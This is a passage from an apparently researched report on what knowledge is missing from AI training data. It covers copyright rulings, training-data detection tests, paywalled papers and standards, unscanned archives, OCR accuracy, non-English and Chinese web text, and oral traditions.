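In the Meta case, the fair-use defence for training succeeded even though the books were pirated. The remaining claim is that Meta distributed the books, because torrent software uploads while it downloads. Meta argued in 2026 that this uploading was also fair use, since it was part of getting the data. The authors can't appeal the training ruling yet. Weld (2026) reports in *Authors Must Wait To Appeal Meta AI Order In 'Tidy Package'* that Chhabria wants it to go to the appeals court together with other cases.

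| Case | Training | Source of the copies | Position in early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic | Fair use | Scanning bought books was fair use; keeping a pirated library was not | Settled for $1.5 billion |
| Kadrey v. Meta | Fair use, for lack of evidence of market harm | Claim over uploading pirated books undecided | Continuing |
| Thomson Reuters v. ROSS | Not fair use, for a search tool that competed with the source | No ruling on piracy | Damages undecided |
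| OpenAI cases | Undecided | Undecided | Awaiting a ruling from Stein |

For a developer in the United States, then, the cheapest legally defensible way to get a book is to buy a used copy and scan it, which costs perhaps a hundredth of what Anthropic paid per pirated work. The legal defense rests on one district judge's opinion, and it doesn't obviously extend to journal papers. Most libraries now subscribe to journals online, under contracts that can restrict copying even where copyright law allows it.

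### Testing whether a model has read a book

Outsiders can't inspect most training corpora, so researchers look for signs of a text in a model's behaviour. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025) describes a test on 34 legally obtained books from O'Reilly Media, a technical publisher that keeps most of its text behind a paywall. The researchers showed a model a genuine passage mixed with paraphrases of it and asked which was the original. If a model picks correctly more often for books published before its training cutoff than for later ones, it was probably trained on the earlier books.

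The AUROC for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was 0.82, so in a random pair with one book from each group, the older book gets the higher score 82 times in 100. Guessing would give 50. The smaller GPT-4o Mini and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo showed no such recognition.

This evidence is suggestive but not strong. The researchers warn that the sample is small and the confidence intervals wide, and one of them, Tim O'Reilly, founded the publisher. Newer books might also be harder to recognise for reasons unrelated to training, such as unfamiliar topics. A high score also doesn't show how the text got into the corpus, since shadow libraries hold many O'Reilly books and readers post extracts. The negative result for GPT-4o Mini is hard to interpret because a small model may train on a book and retain too little to pass the test.

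Another test is to give a model the start of a passage and see whether it completes the rest word for word. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports that models could sometimes do this even when their training data didn't contain that exact run of words, for instance because it contained a slightly different version. A match therefore doesn't prove that the model trained on the passage itself. Failing to complete a passage also proves little about whether the model trained on it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) cites other 2026 work on how further training of a finished model can bring out verbatim recall of copyrighted books.

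Alsup assumed that Claude's underlying models had memorised the plaintiffs' books almost verbatim, because the plaintiffs alleged it and it did not affect his ruling. But verbatim recall matters more to lawyers than to readers. A model might recite a page on bridge design and still misapply it, or apply the method correctly without retaining a single sentence, so tests of wording can't show whether it can use the content. A better test would be to ask the model about the content with and without the text, as a firm could do with its own files.

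### How much gets through without the full paper

Much of a paywalled paper's content is available outside the paywall. The abstract is usually free, later papers cite the main result, and a review may give it a paragraph. Suppose a metallurgist publishes a paper on a stronger aluminium alloy. The abstract, 250 of the paper's 6,000 words, gives the composition and the gain in strength, and citing papers repeat the gain. The heating rate, the time in the furnace and the batches that cracked are in the body of the paper or its supplementary files, and few people have a reason to repeat them. A model trained without access to the full paper could probably identify the alloy and say roughly how strong it is, but its instructions for making it would be guesswork.

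Preprints and repository copies matter more because they contain the full text. Céspedes and colleagues cite an estimate that publishers' own policies would let authors post free copies of more than 80 percent of papers. Far fewer are posted, so part of the paywall remains only because authors don't share copies they are allowed to share. That is changing in some fields. *Growing Open Access in Chemistry* (2026), from the American Chemical Society's publishing arm, reports 67 percent more preprints since 2023. But free papers often lack the underlying data and code. In the astrophysics sample, where four papers in five were open, only 2.1 percent came with open data and 0.6 percent with open code.

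Paywalls don't seem to select for technologically relevant papers, judging by the papers that patents cite. If they did, the gap in training data would be serious. Maddi and colleagues compared the cited papers with the literature as a whole and found that, within each broad domain, closed papers appeared about as often as their share of the literature would predict. They also measured how closely each paper's abstract resembled the abstract of the patent citing it, and papers from fully open journals scored as high as closed ones or higher. However, comparing abstracts can't show whether the closed papers contain better methods, and most of the papers that patents cite are still closed.

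### Standards, handbooks, reports and theses

Paywalls on engineering standards are harder to get around. Bodies such as ISO and ASTM International sell documents that specify, for example, how thick a pressure vessel's wall must be or how to test a weld. Textbooks paraphrase the popular ones, but engineers need the actual tables of limits. In 2023, a US federal appeals court ruled that a non-profit could post standards that governments had written into law, which made some of them free to read. Models still may not be trained on the free copies, because filters like the one for Olmo 3 discard PDFs full of numbers.

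Developers can buy and scan engineering handbooks, and shadow libraries carry many of them. Law360's *Meta Hit With Textbook Authors' IP Suit Over AI Training* reports that textbook authors have sued Meta over Llama, but the complaint is an allegation and doesn't establish which titles Meta used. Some conference papers are open, but STM counts them together with journal articles, so its total doesn't show how many of the closed half of the papers come from engineering meetings.

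Industry reports may be the hardest of all to obtain. Research firms sell them to subscribers under contract, so there are few second-hand copies to buy and scan. A licence would give developers access, but a model that repeated the figures to everyone would hurt sales of the firm's next report. Many universities now post theses online for free, and a doctoral thesis often includes failed runs and detailed settings that its author cut from the published paper. Older theses are mostly on library shelves, out of reach of web crawlers and not available from booksellers.

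## How much is still only on paper?

Old theses are a small part of the paper that web crawlers can't reach. Libraries and archives have been scanning their holdings for over twenty years, but by almost any count most are still unscanned. The counts measure different things, and some are old.

### Books, archives and museums

In 2004 Google announced a plan to index every book ever published. Asterisk's *The Internet promised easy access to every book ever written* says that Google scanned the books of large research libraries, which usually received copies of the scans. Most of these libraries pooled their copies in HathiTrust, a digital library they set up in 2008. HathiTrust held more than 18 million items in April 2025, according to its *About the Collection*.

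Many of these are duplicates. According to EdSurge's *What Happened to Google's Effort to Scan Millions of University Library Books?* (2017), the collection then had 15.7 million volumes but only about 8 million distinct items. At the same ratio, today's 18 million volumes would include about 9 million distinct items, or 7 percent of the 130 million titles that Google estimated in 2010. Google's own collection is larger. In 2019 the company said it had scanned more than 40 million books, which would be 31 percent of those titles if none were duplicates. Libraries are still joining, including Penn Libraries in the fall of 2025.

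Archives are further behind. On April 8, 2026, the US National Archives (2026) held 13.5 billion pieces of paper and had 500 million digitised pages in its online catalogue. That is 3.7 percent of the paper, or less if many sheets have writing on both sides.

The best-known figures for Europe come from ENUMERATE, a 2017 survey that almost 1,000 museums, libraries and archives answered. On average, they had digitised 22 percent of their collections, according to Arendsen's *Charting trends in digitisation of heritage collections*. But Europeana's web page *Digital reproduction of analogue collections* (2016, later updated with results from the same survey) gives 16 percent. The true share is probably smaller, according to the page, because the average gives a village museum as much weight as a national library. An earlier survey, *NUMERIC*, found about 19 percent. The share has stayed near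 one fifth partly because collections grow while institutions scan them.

Nobody has a better total. The European Commission's *The Future of Europe's Past* (2025) reviews progress from November 2021 to November 2023. Ten of the 26 governments that replied had no national count, and the rest counted in different units. France pointed out that one institution may count a newspaper by the issue, another by the article and another by the page. The largest archives in Flanders still have about 18 million pages to scan, and Finland's national archive digitised about 98 million files.

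### Time and cost for one archive

The US National Archives had 205 million digitised pages in its online catalogue in August 2022 (Tudico, 2022, *National Archives Tops 200 Million Digitized Pages in Online Catalog*). The archive and its partners have added about 80 million pages a year since then, and at that rate the remaining 13 billion would take about 160 years. In its *FY 2027 Annual Performance Plan*, the National Archives aims for 750 million pages by 2030. That works out at only 62 million a year, a rate at which the remaining pages would take about 210 years.

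Even this is optimistic, because new paper keeps arriving. In 2024 the archive took in 88,498 cubic feet of records on paper, film and other physical media. At the 2,500 pages per cubic foot that the National Archives uses in its *Record Group Explorer*, that would be up to 220 million pages, nearly three times what the archive scans in a year. The intake should shrink as government offices stop using paper, but for now the unscanned backlog is probably growing.

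The cost of scanning depends mostly on the condition of the paper. At assumed prices of 10 cents a page for loose modern sheets that a machine can feed and $1 for fragile or bound pages that someone has to turn by hand, the backlog would cost between $1.3 billion and $13 billion. The archive's 2022 budget was $695 million, so it couldn't pay even the lower sum without outside money. A large AI developer could, since that sum is less than Anthropic's settlement with authors. But finishing within ten years would also require scanning 16 times as fast as now, with enough staff and machines to do it.

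If the average page has 250 words, the 13 billion pages hold about 4.3 trillion tokens. That is nearly half the cleaned data pool for Olmo 3, but less than 1 percent of the median estimate for the indexed web.

### Why scanning is selective

The choice of what to scan often follows the interests of whoever pays. Partners such as Ancestry.com and FamilySearch, which help people trace their families, supplied more than 153 million of the National Archives pages at an earlier stage of the project. They presumably preferred documents full of names, such as census forms and military files, to reports on bridge maintenance. Between 2023 and 2025, five American university libraries tried choosing by subject, and their two topics were Puerto Rico and insect pollinators such as bees (Price 2026, *Final Report Available*). The European institutions in the 2017 survey planned to digitise only about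 40 percent of their collections beyond what they had already done, so they saw no need to scan some 44 percent.

The archive then has to send the chosen material to a scanner and get it back, unless the scanning is done on site. Items can also be missed at this stage. When a team at Harvard tried to retrieve Google's scans of the library's books, 70,922 of the 1,075,899 volumes on Google's list were unavailable. The team suspects that many of them were never scanned, and that the library had only uploaded their catalogue entries.

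### Reading the scans

A scan is a picture of a page. Software has to recognise the letters before the page can be searched, and a developer needs the recognised text in the right order to use it in an ordinary text corpus. Text recognition is more than 99 percent accurate on clean printed pages, so some commentators now call it a solved problem.

Boillet, Tarride and Kermorvant (2026) disagree in *METATR*. They work at Teklia, a Paris company that specialises in document recognition, and tested 16 systems on 453 images, most of them handwritten, in 29 languages. They measured the character error rate, which is the number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to correct the output, as a percentage of the correct text's length. The rate can exceed 100 percent when a model invents text.

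| Documents | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed English and French newspapers, 1925–1930 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Modern English handwriting | 4.0 | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| Handwritten English papers, University of Iowa | 4.3 | 3.6 | 12.9 |
| French parish and civil records, 1600–1800 | 10.2 | 13.0 | 36.9 |
| Dutch ships' journals, 16th–18th centuries | 49.7 | 27.8 | 77.4 |
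| German administrative records, 1470–1805 | 56.3 | 48.8 | 72.8 |
| All printed pages | 17.6 | 53.5 | 58.9 |
| All handwritten pages | 28.5 | 31.2 | 59.5 |

*Character error rate, in percent.*

The overall averages are high partly because the test includes scripts that most models read badly, such as Khmer. The models would probably read a typical American office file about as well as they read the Iowa papers. The test also used only ten images from most collections and gave each model the same one-line instruction. All three models date from late 2025, so newer ones may do better. Speed is less of a problem. Gemini 3 Pro took about ten seconds per hundred words, so about 10,000 copies running in parallel could read the whole National Archives backlog in a little over a year.

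An error rate of 4 percent is tolerable in a letter, where a reader can usually guess the misread word, but less so in numerical data. If errors fell at random, about 15 percent of four-digit measurements would contain one, and the neighbouring words would seldom reveal it.

*Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR* (2025) reports that several models made far more errors on pages with complex layouts or many lines, although the best models were less affected. The Harvard team found that volumes consisting mainly of tables, graphs or sheet music came out garbled. Even when the software reads every number in a table correctly, the plain-text output may not show which row and column each belongs to.

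METATR has no engineering drawings, so its results don't show how well models read them. Drawings are harder to read in one respect, because most of their information is in the lines. Text recognised from a drawing of a pump might list every dimension without showing which part each one measures. A model that accepts images could use the drawing itself, but only if the developer kept the scan as well as the text.

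### What one library added

Harvard's books show how much text a large library yields after all this work. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset made from scans of the library's books that Harvard and Google began making in 2006. The dataset contains 983,004 volumes and 242 billion tokens, which is 2.6 percent of the cleaned pool for Olmo 3 and about 0.05 percent of the indexed web. The full collection averages about 230,000 tokens per volume. If the 130 million titles that Google counted averaged between 100,000 and 230,000 tokens each, they would total 13 to 30 trillion tokens, at most 6 percent of the indexed web.

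The team's quality checks suggest that text recognition mostly worked well on ordinary prose. Google's recognition scores average 88 out of 100, and a second program gave nearly the same average. But the two scores differ by about 10 points for books from the 18th and 20th centuries, and the team couldn't fully explain why. A small classifier marked 13 percent of text lines as noise or broken text. That figure is rough, because the classifier matched its test labels only 71 percent of the time, and another model had generated those labels. About 4 percent of the volumes are likely near-duplicates.

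The catalogue records are patchy. Only 43 percent of the volumes came with any subject heading, and the team could not reliably date 32 percent. Of the volumes it could date, 89 percent appeared between 1820 and 1920. To fill in the subjects, the team trained a model on titles, authors and other catalogue details. Literature and language made up 24 percent, law 13 percent and technology 1.7 percent, or 18,217 volumes. If the technology volumes are of average length, they contain about 4 billion tokens, mostly describing methods from a century or more ago.

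Copyright explains much of the collection's age. The team released only volumes that HathiTrust's records list as free of known copyright, which was easy because the collection is so old. Scholars can run statistical analyses on HathiTrust's texts of newer books, but the library can't simply hand over the books. Even the Harvard release has a noncommercial licence, and the terms in the Institutional Data Initiative's *Institutional Books 1.0* let users share only results that could not replace the original text. A company that wants to train a commercial model would need other terms or have to scan the same public-domain books again.

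So these books spent up to 19 years as scans before outside developers could download them as a dataset. Google, however, kept its own copies and could have trained on them at any time. Digitised archive pages can also remain out of reach, because text crawlers get nothing from an image unless the website provides a transcription, and pages with badly recognised text may fail a developer's quality filters.

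### What is on the unscanned paper

Among paper documents, books are the most likely to repeat something already online, because printers make many copies and later authors reuse the content. An unpublished record usually exists only once. A land deed settles who owns a particular field, a botanist's notebook records which plants grew in a valley that has since been flooded, and a court file contains testimony that no law report printed. Laboratory notebooks and factory logs also record failed attempts. Old records can still be useful. Climate researchers, for example, use ships' logs to reconstruct past winds, which nobody can go back and measure. Yet the old Dutch ships' journals are among the documents that models read worst.

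No survey measures how much of this paper is both unique and still useful, but requests to the National Archives are a partial guide. In 2024 the Archives fulfilled 1.6 million requests for veterans' records, while researchers visited its reading rooms 45,144 times and received 278,469 items. Most of the documented demand is therefore for facts about particular people, which are important to a veteran claiming a pension but of little use to a company building turbines.

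The archive also holds 10 million maps, charts, and architectural and engineering drawings, though it doesn't say how many are engineering drawings. A drawing of a 1930s dam is still useful to whoever repairs the dam, but a searchable scan would serve them better than a model that was trained on it once and might get a dimension wrong. Old factory records are harder to count. Many belong to private firms, which in most countries have no general duty to deposit them in a public archive and may throw them away when they close.

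Governments deliberately destroy most of their paper too. In 2023 the National Archives' storage centres disposed of more than 1.5 million cubic feet of agency records, while agencies transferred about 52,000 cubic feet to the permanent collection. By the archive's conversion rate, that is roughly 3.8 billion pages destroyed and 130 million, or about 3 percent, kept. Much of the discarded paper must have been routine, such as old tax forms and invoices. But archivists choose what to keep mainly for its legal and historical value, so a depot's repair logs may well be destroyed while the minister's letters about the depot are kept.

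## What is missing from languages other than English and from closed national internets?

Even digital text can be hard for a developer to collect if it isn't in English. Filters such as the one for Olmo 3 discard it, crawlers find less of it, and in China much of it is in apps and databases that foreign crawlers can't reach.

### How much of the corpus is in each language

Common Crawl's language statistics count web pages, not tokens. They classify each page by the main language that Common Crawl's software detects, according to their description on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) made their own count in *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* and found that 45.14 percent of pages were in English and 5.19 percent in Chinese. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026)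 gives similar shares, 42.1 and 5.6 percent, and compares them with the languages' shares of the world's speakers, 18.5 percent for English and 14.3 percent for Chinese. The share of pages in English is therefore more than twice its share of speakers, while the share in Chinese is well under half.

*FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025), the main public corpus for languages other than English, starts from the pages that English-only corpora discard. It takes the roughly 60 percent of Common Crawl documents that did not pass an English filter, removes duplicates and low-quality pages, and keeps 5 billion documents, or 20 terabytes of text. The table compares five languages in the corpus with patent applications in 2023, as counted by the World Intellectual Property Organization.

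| Language | Words in FineWeb2 (billion) | Documents (million) | Share of documents (percent) | Patent applications at the national office (percent of world total) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 589 | 699 | 14 | 1 |
| Chinese | 544 | 636 | 13 | 47 |
| Japanese | 331 | 400 | 8 | 8 |
| German | 262 | 496 | 10 | 2 |
| Korean | 49 | 61 | 1 | 7 |

Word counts are a fairer comparison than bytes, because a Cyrillic letter takes two bytes and a Russian word takes up more space than its Chinese equivalent. In bytes, Russian is much further ahead, with 5.82 terabytes to 2.42 for Chinese.

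Patent shares are a crude guide to technical output. Many Chinese applications never lead to a filing abroad, and German firms often file at the European Patent Office instead of the German one. Even so, the mismatch for Chinese and Korean is too large for these filing habits to explain.

Scientific papers are more heavily English than the web. About three quarters of the papers in the OpenAlex catalogue are labelled as English, but *Evaluating the Linguistic Coverage of OpenAlex* (Céspedes, Kozlowski and colleagues, 2025) found, from a hand check of 6,836 articles, that the labels overstate English. The catalogue also omits most Chinese journals on industrial technology, so the true English share must be lower, but nobody has a complete list of papers from which to calculate it.

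### Which technical literatures are thin

Of the five languages, Korean is the most underrepresented for its size. South Korea is a leading maker of memory chips, ships and batteries, yet only about one in eighty FineWeb2 documents is in Korean. This is partly because Koreans hold many of their online discussions in members-only groups on the search portal Naver.

Japanese has plenty of general web text, but not necessarily much technical text. Recipes and hotel reviews count toward the total as much as a machine-tool maker's application notes, and nobody has published a breakdown of the corpus by subject for each language. The same applies to German and Russian, which also have large older literatures, much of them on paper. American publishers translated leading Soviet physics journals from 1955 onwards, so some Russian science exists in English. Most of it is behind a paywall, and ordinary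 Soviet factory manuals had no such readership abroad.

In Chinese, both the quantity and the quality of what the crawler collects are problems. Zhang and colleagues took a 1 percent sample of the Chinese pages in each February crawl from 2021 to 2026 and sorted frequent phrases into normal content and five kinds of "pollution", such as pornography and gambling. Pollution made up 35 percent of the phrases in 2024 and 79.5 percent in 2026.

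That doesn't mean four fifths of Chinese web text is junk, because the team counted only tokens of three or more Chinese characters. Most ordinary Chinese words have one or two, so the method favours the long stock phrases on spam sites. The junk categories also include the name of a popular video game. The comparison between corpora is more reliable because the team used the same method for each. It gave less than 1 percent for five collections curated by Chinese teams, so clean Chinese text is available to developers who choose their sources carefully.

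Estimates of how much Chinese text the web contains differ widely. OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism*, from an observatory of linguistic diversity online, puts Chinese at 19.04 percent of all web pages and English at 20.08 percent. Among the million most visited sites, it puts them at 2.77 and 21.77 percent, or about one Chinese page for every eight in English. Common Crawl has about one for every nine. The two sources therefore disagree about the rest of the web, where Common Crawl may be missing a great many Chinese pages or the observatory may be overestimating them.

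### WeChat and the disappearing Chinese web

Much of what Chinese people write never appears on the open web. WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, has over a billion users, and newspapers, hospitals, firms and individual engineers publish articles there through public accounts. Each article has an ordinary web address, but Tencent uses robots.txt to keep most search engines out. In October 2021 some of these articles briefly appeared in Google and Bing. Tencent blamed a fault in its robots.txt settings and fixed it. Group chats, where a factory's suppliers might discuss a defective part, are private.

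*Infini-News* (2026) describes a collection of 1.3 billion news articles from Common Crawl, of which 506.8 million are in English, 88.3 million in Russian and only 15.6 million in Chinese.

Older Chinese pages are also disappearing. China officially counted 5.3 million websites in 2017 and 3.9 million in 2023. In 2024 the blogger He Jiayan searched Baidu, China's main search engine, for pages from 1998 to 2005 about Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, and got one result. This is only an anecdote, because search engines date pages unreliably. Common Crawl has no captures from those years because it began collecting in 2008.

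### The CNKI database

Chinese research is concentrated in one commercial portal, the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI). Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023) cites an estimate that CNKI holds more than 90 percent of the scholarly work published in China. According to South China Morning Post's *A portal to China is closing*, about 40 percent of the material CNKI sells to subscribers is available nowhere else.

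On April 1, 2023, CNKI cut off foreign users from its theses, conference proceedings, statistical yearbooks and census data, apparently in response to a directive from the security services, but kept its main journals database open to them. The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) describes similar limits on foreign access to Chinese company records, though researchers said they could still do their work.

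The restrictions on CNKI lasted about a year. By March 2024, standards and conference proceedings were available again, according to *Chinese regulatory actions impact map* (2024) by East View, CNKI's foreign distributor. Access to theses was still being tested, beginning with literature, education and economics, so engineering and science theses were among the last to return. *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* (2024), a notice from the University of California's digital library, confirms that all subjects were back by April. Some journal articles were still missing because CNKI had separately withdrawn them to check their copyright.

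The episode shows that a government can close such a source quickly, but CNKI's papers are now missing from training corpora for a different reason. They are behind a paywall, and a library subscription that lets a professor read a thesis doesn't give an AI company the right to train on the whole collection.

### Russia, Iran and North Korea

Censorship at home doesn't necessarily make a country's text scarce abroad. Russia blocks many foreign sites, yet Russian is the largest language in FineWeb2. Russian's share of the web may be shrinking. W3Techs, which surveys the languages of websites, put it at 8.6 percent in early 2021 and 3.6 percent in February 2026. But the English share also swung by 14 points during those years, so changes in the survey's sample may explain part of the fall. Since 2022 some Russian government sites have also refused visitors from abroad.

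Iran filters what its residents can read, but Persian still accounts for 59 million FineWeb2 documents, nearly as many as Korean. Some of these come from Afghanistan and from Iranians living abroad. North Korea is the extreme case, where most of the few people with network access can reach only a domestic network separate from the internet. In 2016, a misconfigured server exposed the country's list of 28 public web domains.

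### What English-language reviews miss

Researchers often search only in English when they review evidence, and the studies they miss give some idea of what an English corpus would lack. Amano and colleagues, in *Tapping into Non-English-Language Science for the Conservation of Global Biodiversity* (2021), screened 419,679 papers in 16 languages for tests of whether a conservation measure worked. They found 1,234, compared with 4,412 in English, so an English-only review would miss about 22 percent of the total. Adding the other languages extended geographical coverage by 12 to 25 percent, mostly in regions rich in wildlife, though the studies in those languages tended to have weaker designs.

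The loss seems smaller in medicine. *Excluding Non-English Publications from Evidence-Syntheses Did Not Change Conclusions* (Nussbaumer-Streit et al., 2020) reports the result of removing non-English studies from a sample of reviews by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence. This makes sense if a drug works much the same way in Japan as in the United States, whereas a study of a Japanese frog has no English substitute. But the test covered only studies that the Cochrane reviewers had found, and they may have missed papers in Chinese databases. Industrial knowledge probably falls in between, since some of it, such as the melting point of a solder, applies everywhere, and some applies only to a particular ore or a locally made machine.

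### Whether models carry knowledge between languages

Once a developer had collected a source, its language would hardly matter if a model could use a fact learned in Japanese equally well in English. In *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) tested this on five models whose weights are free to download. They asked two sets of questions, each in several languages, about local facts that probably appear in only one or a few languages, such as details of a Serbian monastery.

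Even the best results were poor. On one set, Qwen3-235B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered 32.8 percent of questions correctly when the question and the source language used the same script, such as the Latin alphabet, and 26.0 percent when they didn't. The team used a regression, a statistical method for separating the effects of several factors, to allow for question difficulty and how well each model read each language. Sharing a script raised the chance of a correct answer by 12 to 13 percentage points, and the team detected no further gain from sharing a language as well.

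Names seem to be part of the problem. When the team gave three of the models the key name in its original language, scores rose by 2.1 points on cross-script questions and 0.5 points on the others. So some of the knowledge was in the models, but they failed to connect the transliterated name with the original. Training two models on a few hundred examples of how to reason about such names helped a little, raising one score from 18.1 to 18.9 percent. The team acknowledges that translation errors may have made some cross-script questions harder, which would exaggerate the gap.

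Transfer out of English is also incomplete. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) kept Persian text about certain subjects out of a model's training data, then asked the model about those subjects in Persian. The transfer score was 39.9 percent, so the model could not access most of what it had learned in English when asked in Persian. General knowledge transfers better. For the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), Naver asked its model culture-neutral multiple-choice questions in both Korean and English. The model got 74.5 percent right in both languages and 16.5 percent right in only one.

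None of these tests covers engineering. Technical facts may cross scripts more easily than facts about monasteries, because formulas, units and many product codes look the same everywhere. A common Chinese structural steel, for example, is called Q355 in both Chinese and English. But operators' slang for a fault on a rolling mill isn't shared across languages. A user who suspects the answer exists only in Chinese should probably ask in Chinese, or at least supply the Chinese term.

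### Do Chinese developers have a data advantage?

Chinese developers can use the English web as well as their own, and JoyAI-LLM Flash was trained on both. But most large American developers also train on many languages, and they can download the curated Chinese collections that Zhang and colleagues found to be clean. The knowledge that remains exclusive to China is mainly closed and belongs to particular companies. Tencent can use WeChat's public articles in its own products, for example, but its rivals have no right to copy them.

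CNKI also restricts Chinese companies' use of its material. In August 2024 it sent Metaso, a Chinese AI search company, a 28-page letter objecting to the use of its abstracts in search results, and Metaso stopped including them. A Chinese developer may find it easier to negotiate a licence, and the government could press CNKI to grant one, but developers don't get free access just by being in China.

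Censorship also limits the data Chinese developers can use. Under a 2024 standard from China's cybersecurity standards committee, they should not collect from any source in which more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or harmful, a category that includes political material. The rule applies to whole sources, so a forum with many political arguments could be excluded, including its threads on engine repair. Most technical writing should remain available, but candid accounts of industrial accidents or failed state projects may not.

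Local expertise may be a more lasting advantage. Penedo and colleagues found that corpora designed by speakers of a language sometimes produced better models than their own automatic method. But American developers can hire such people, and they can also learn from Chinese models through distillation, or training one model on the answers of another. Two of the five models in the script experiment, Qwen3 and GLM-4.5-Air, are Chinese, and anyone can download them and ask them millions of questions in Chinese. However, distillation passes on only what the first model can recall, and Qwen3-235B answered fewer than a third of the questions about rare local facts. An American developer would still need the original source for a fact such as a furnace setting that appears in only one Chinese thesis.

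## What is missing from oral traditions and unwritten languages?

Speakers of several thousand smaller languages write them rarely or never, and pass on much of what they know by talking, singing and demonstrating. Developers can't crawl or scan this knowledge until someone records it.

### How many languages have writing, text or recordings

Ethnologue's *How many languages in the world are unwritten?*, a page from the most widely used language catalogue, counts 7,168 living languages, of which 4,178 have a developed writing system and 2,990 are "likely unwritten". The unwritten count is partly a guess. Omniglot, an online guide to writing systems, cites a database that lists 3,661 languages as written, only 719 as definitely unwritten, and 2,586 as uncertain. Neither source shows how many writing systems are in regular use. Missionaries devised many alphabets to translate the Bible, and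 few people read anything else in some of those languages.

No catalogue records how many languages have enough text to train on, and researchers don't agree on a threshold. In FineWeb2, a multilingual corpus, only about 200 combinations of language and script have at least 10,000 documents each. At the corpus's average document length, 10,000 documents hold about 10 million tokens, or about a millionth of the pool of cleaned training data for Olmo 3.

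Recorded speech covers more languages than text does. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta assembled transcribed recordings in 1,690 languages to train a speech recogniser. The broadest collection covers over 4,000 languages, but most of its recordings are religious and most have no transcripts. Audio can't capture the world's signed languages, of which there are about 150.

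| What exists | Languages |
|---|---|
| Living languages | 7,168 |
| A known writing system | 3,661 to 4,178 |
| Some recorded speech, mostly religious | over 4,000 |
| Recorded speech with transcripts, in Meta's training set | 1,690 |
| A Wikipedia edition | over 300 |
| At least 10,000 documents in FineWeb2 | about 200 |

### Large languages with little text

The number of speakers is a poor guide to how much text a language has online. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but very little presence on the main digital platforms, while Icelandic has about 320,000 speakers and a disproportionately large presence. In *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, Khanna and Li (2025) tried to count the languages that, like Javanese, have many speakers but little digital presence.

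One paper scores each language on vitality and digitality. Vitality combines the number of first-language speakers with a rating of how well the language is passing to the next generation. Digitality combines the language's presence in Common Crawl, Wikipedia, the datasets and models on Hugging Face, and an archive of language resources. The paper classes languages above the median for vitality and below it for digitality as "Invisible Giants", and finds about 2,000 of them, or 27 percent of all languages.

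This count is unreliable. By definition, half of all languages should be above the median for vitality, but the paper's categories put 60 percent there. The charts are divided at zero, so the cutoff may be the average instead. The four categories also add up to 102 percent. The paper says Invisible Giants have millions of speakers, which can't be true of each one, since only about 400 languages have a million speakers or more. Elsewhere it says they have millions collectively, which is a much weaker claim.

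The digital score has a bigger problem. To find web pages in each language, the team used two programs, fastText and CLD3, whose standard versions recognise 176 and about 100 languages respectively. Pages in any other language would not be counted. The total of 7,613 "living" languages also looks wrong, apparently because it includes extinct ones. Ethnologue now lists 7,164 living languages and 451 extinct ones, or 7,615 together.

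The broad pattern is still believable. On the paper's map, much of Africa has less digital presence than the vitality of its languages would predict, and much of Europe has more. Khanna and Li attribute this to colonial history. This is plausible because colonial governments ran schools and courts in their own languages, but the paper doesn't compare this explanation with others, such as income or literacy. Khanna and Li also acknowledge that people may often write these languages in private messaging apps, where the paper's method can't detect them.

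### What oral traditions contain and how people keep them

Holders of oral knowledge have often put it into precise words, which distinguishes it from tacit knowledge. Navigators in the Caroline Islands of Micronesia learn where on the horizon particular stars rise and set, and memorise chants that list which star to steer by between islands. In 1976 one of them, Mau Piailug, guided a canoe some 4,000 kilometres from Hawaii to Tahiti without instruments, on a route he had never sailed. Farmers pass on which seeds suit which slopes and which signs precede the rains, and healers pass on which plants to pick and how to prepare them.

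Oral traditions often combine law and genealogy. The Gitxsan people of British Columbia recite histories, called adaawk, that establish which house owns which territory. They perform them at feasts, where guests from other houses act as witnesses. In *Delgamuukw v. British Columbia* (1997), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that courts must give such histories the same standing as written documents. Audiences who already know a story help keep it accurate, as does song, because a singer who changes a word may break the rhythm.

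Archaeologists have checked some of these accounts. In Vanuatu, people told of a great chief, Roi Mata, who was buried with his followers on the small island of Eretoka. In 1967 the French archaeologist José Garanger dug there and found a chief's grave surrounded by about 50 other skeletons. Later dating put the burial at around 1600, so the story had preserved the place and manner of burial for more than three centuries. The dig couldn't confirm the rest of the tradition, including the claim that Roi Mata had ended a long war.

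A tradition from Gonja, a kingdom in what is now northern Ghana, was less reliable. Around 1900, British officials recorded that the founder had seven sons, each of whom ruled one of the kingdom's seven divisions. Two of the divisions then disappeared, and in the version researchers recorded about sixty years after the first, the founder had five sons. The anthropologist Jack Goody and the literary historian Ian Watt, who described the case in 1963, argued that people without written records adjust the past to fit the present. The number of sons determined who could become king, whereas no one had a stake in moving Roi Mata's grave. An AI developer who recorded only the later version could not have noticed the change.

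### Medicinal knowledge in a single language

Researchers have counted medicinal plant knowledge more thoroughly than most other oral knowledge. In 2021 two ecologists at the University of Zurich, Rodrigo Cámara-Leret and Jordi Bascompte, linked 12,495 medicinal uses of 3,597 plant species to 236 Indigenous languages in North America, northwest Amazonia and New Guinea. More than 75 percent of the uses were known to speakers of only one language, according to the University of Zurich's *Language Extinction*.

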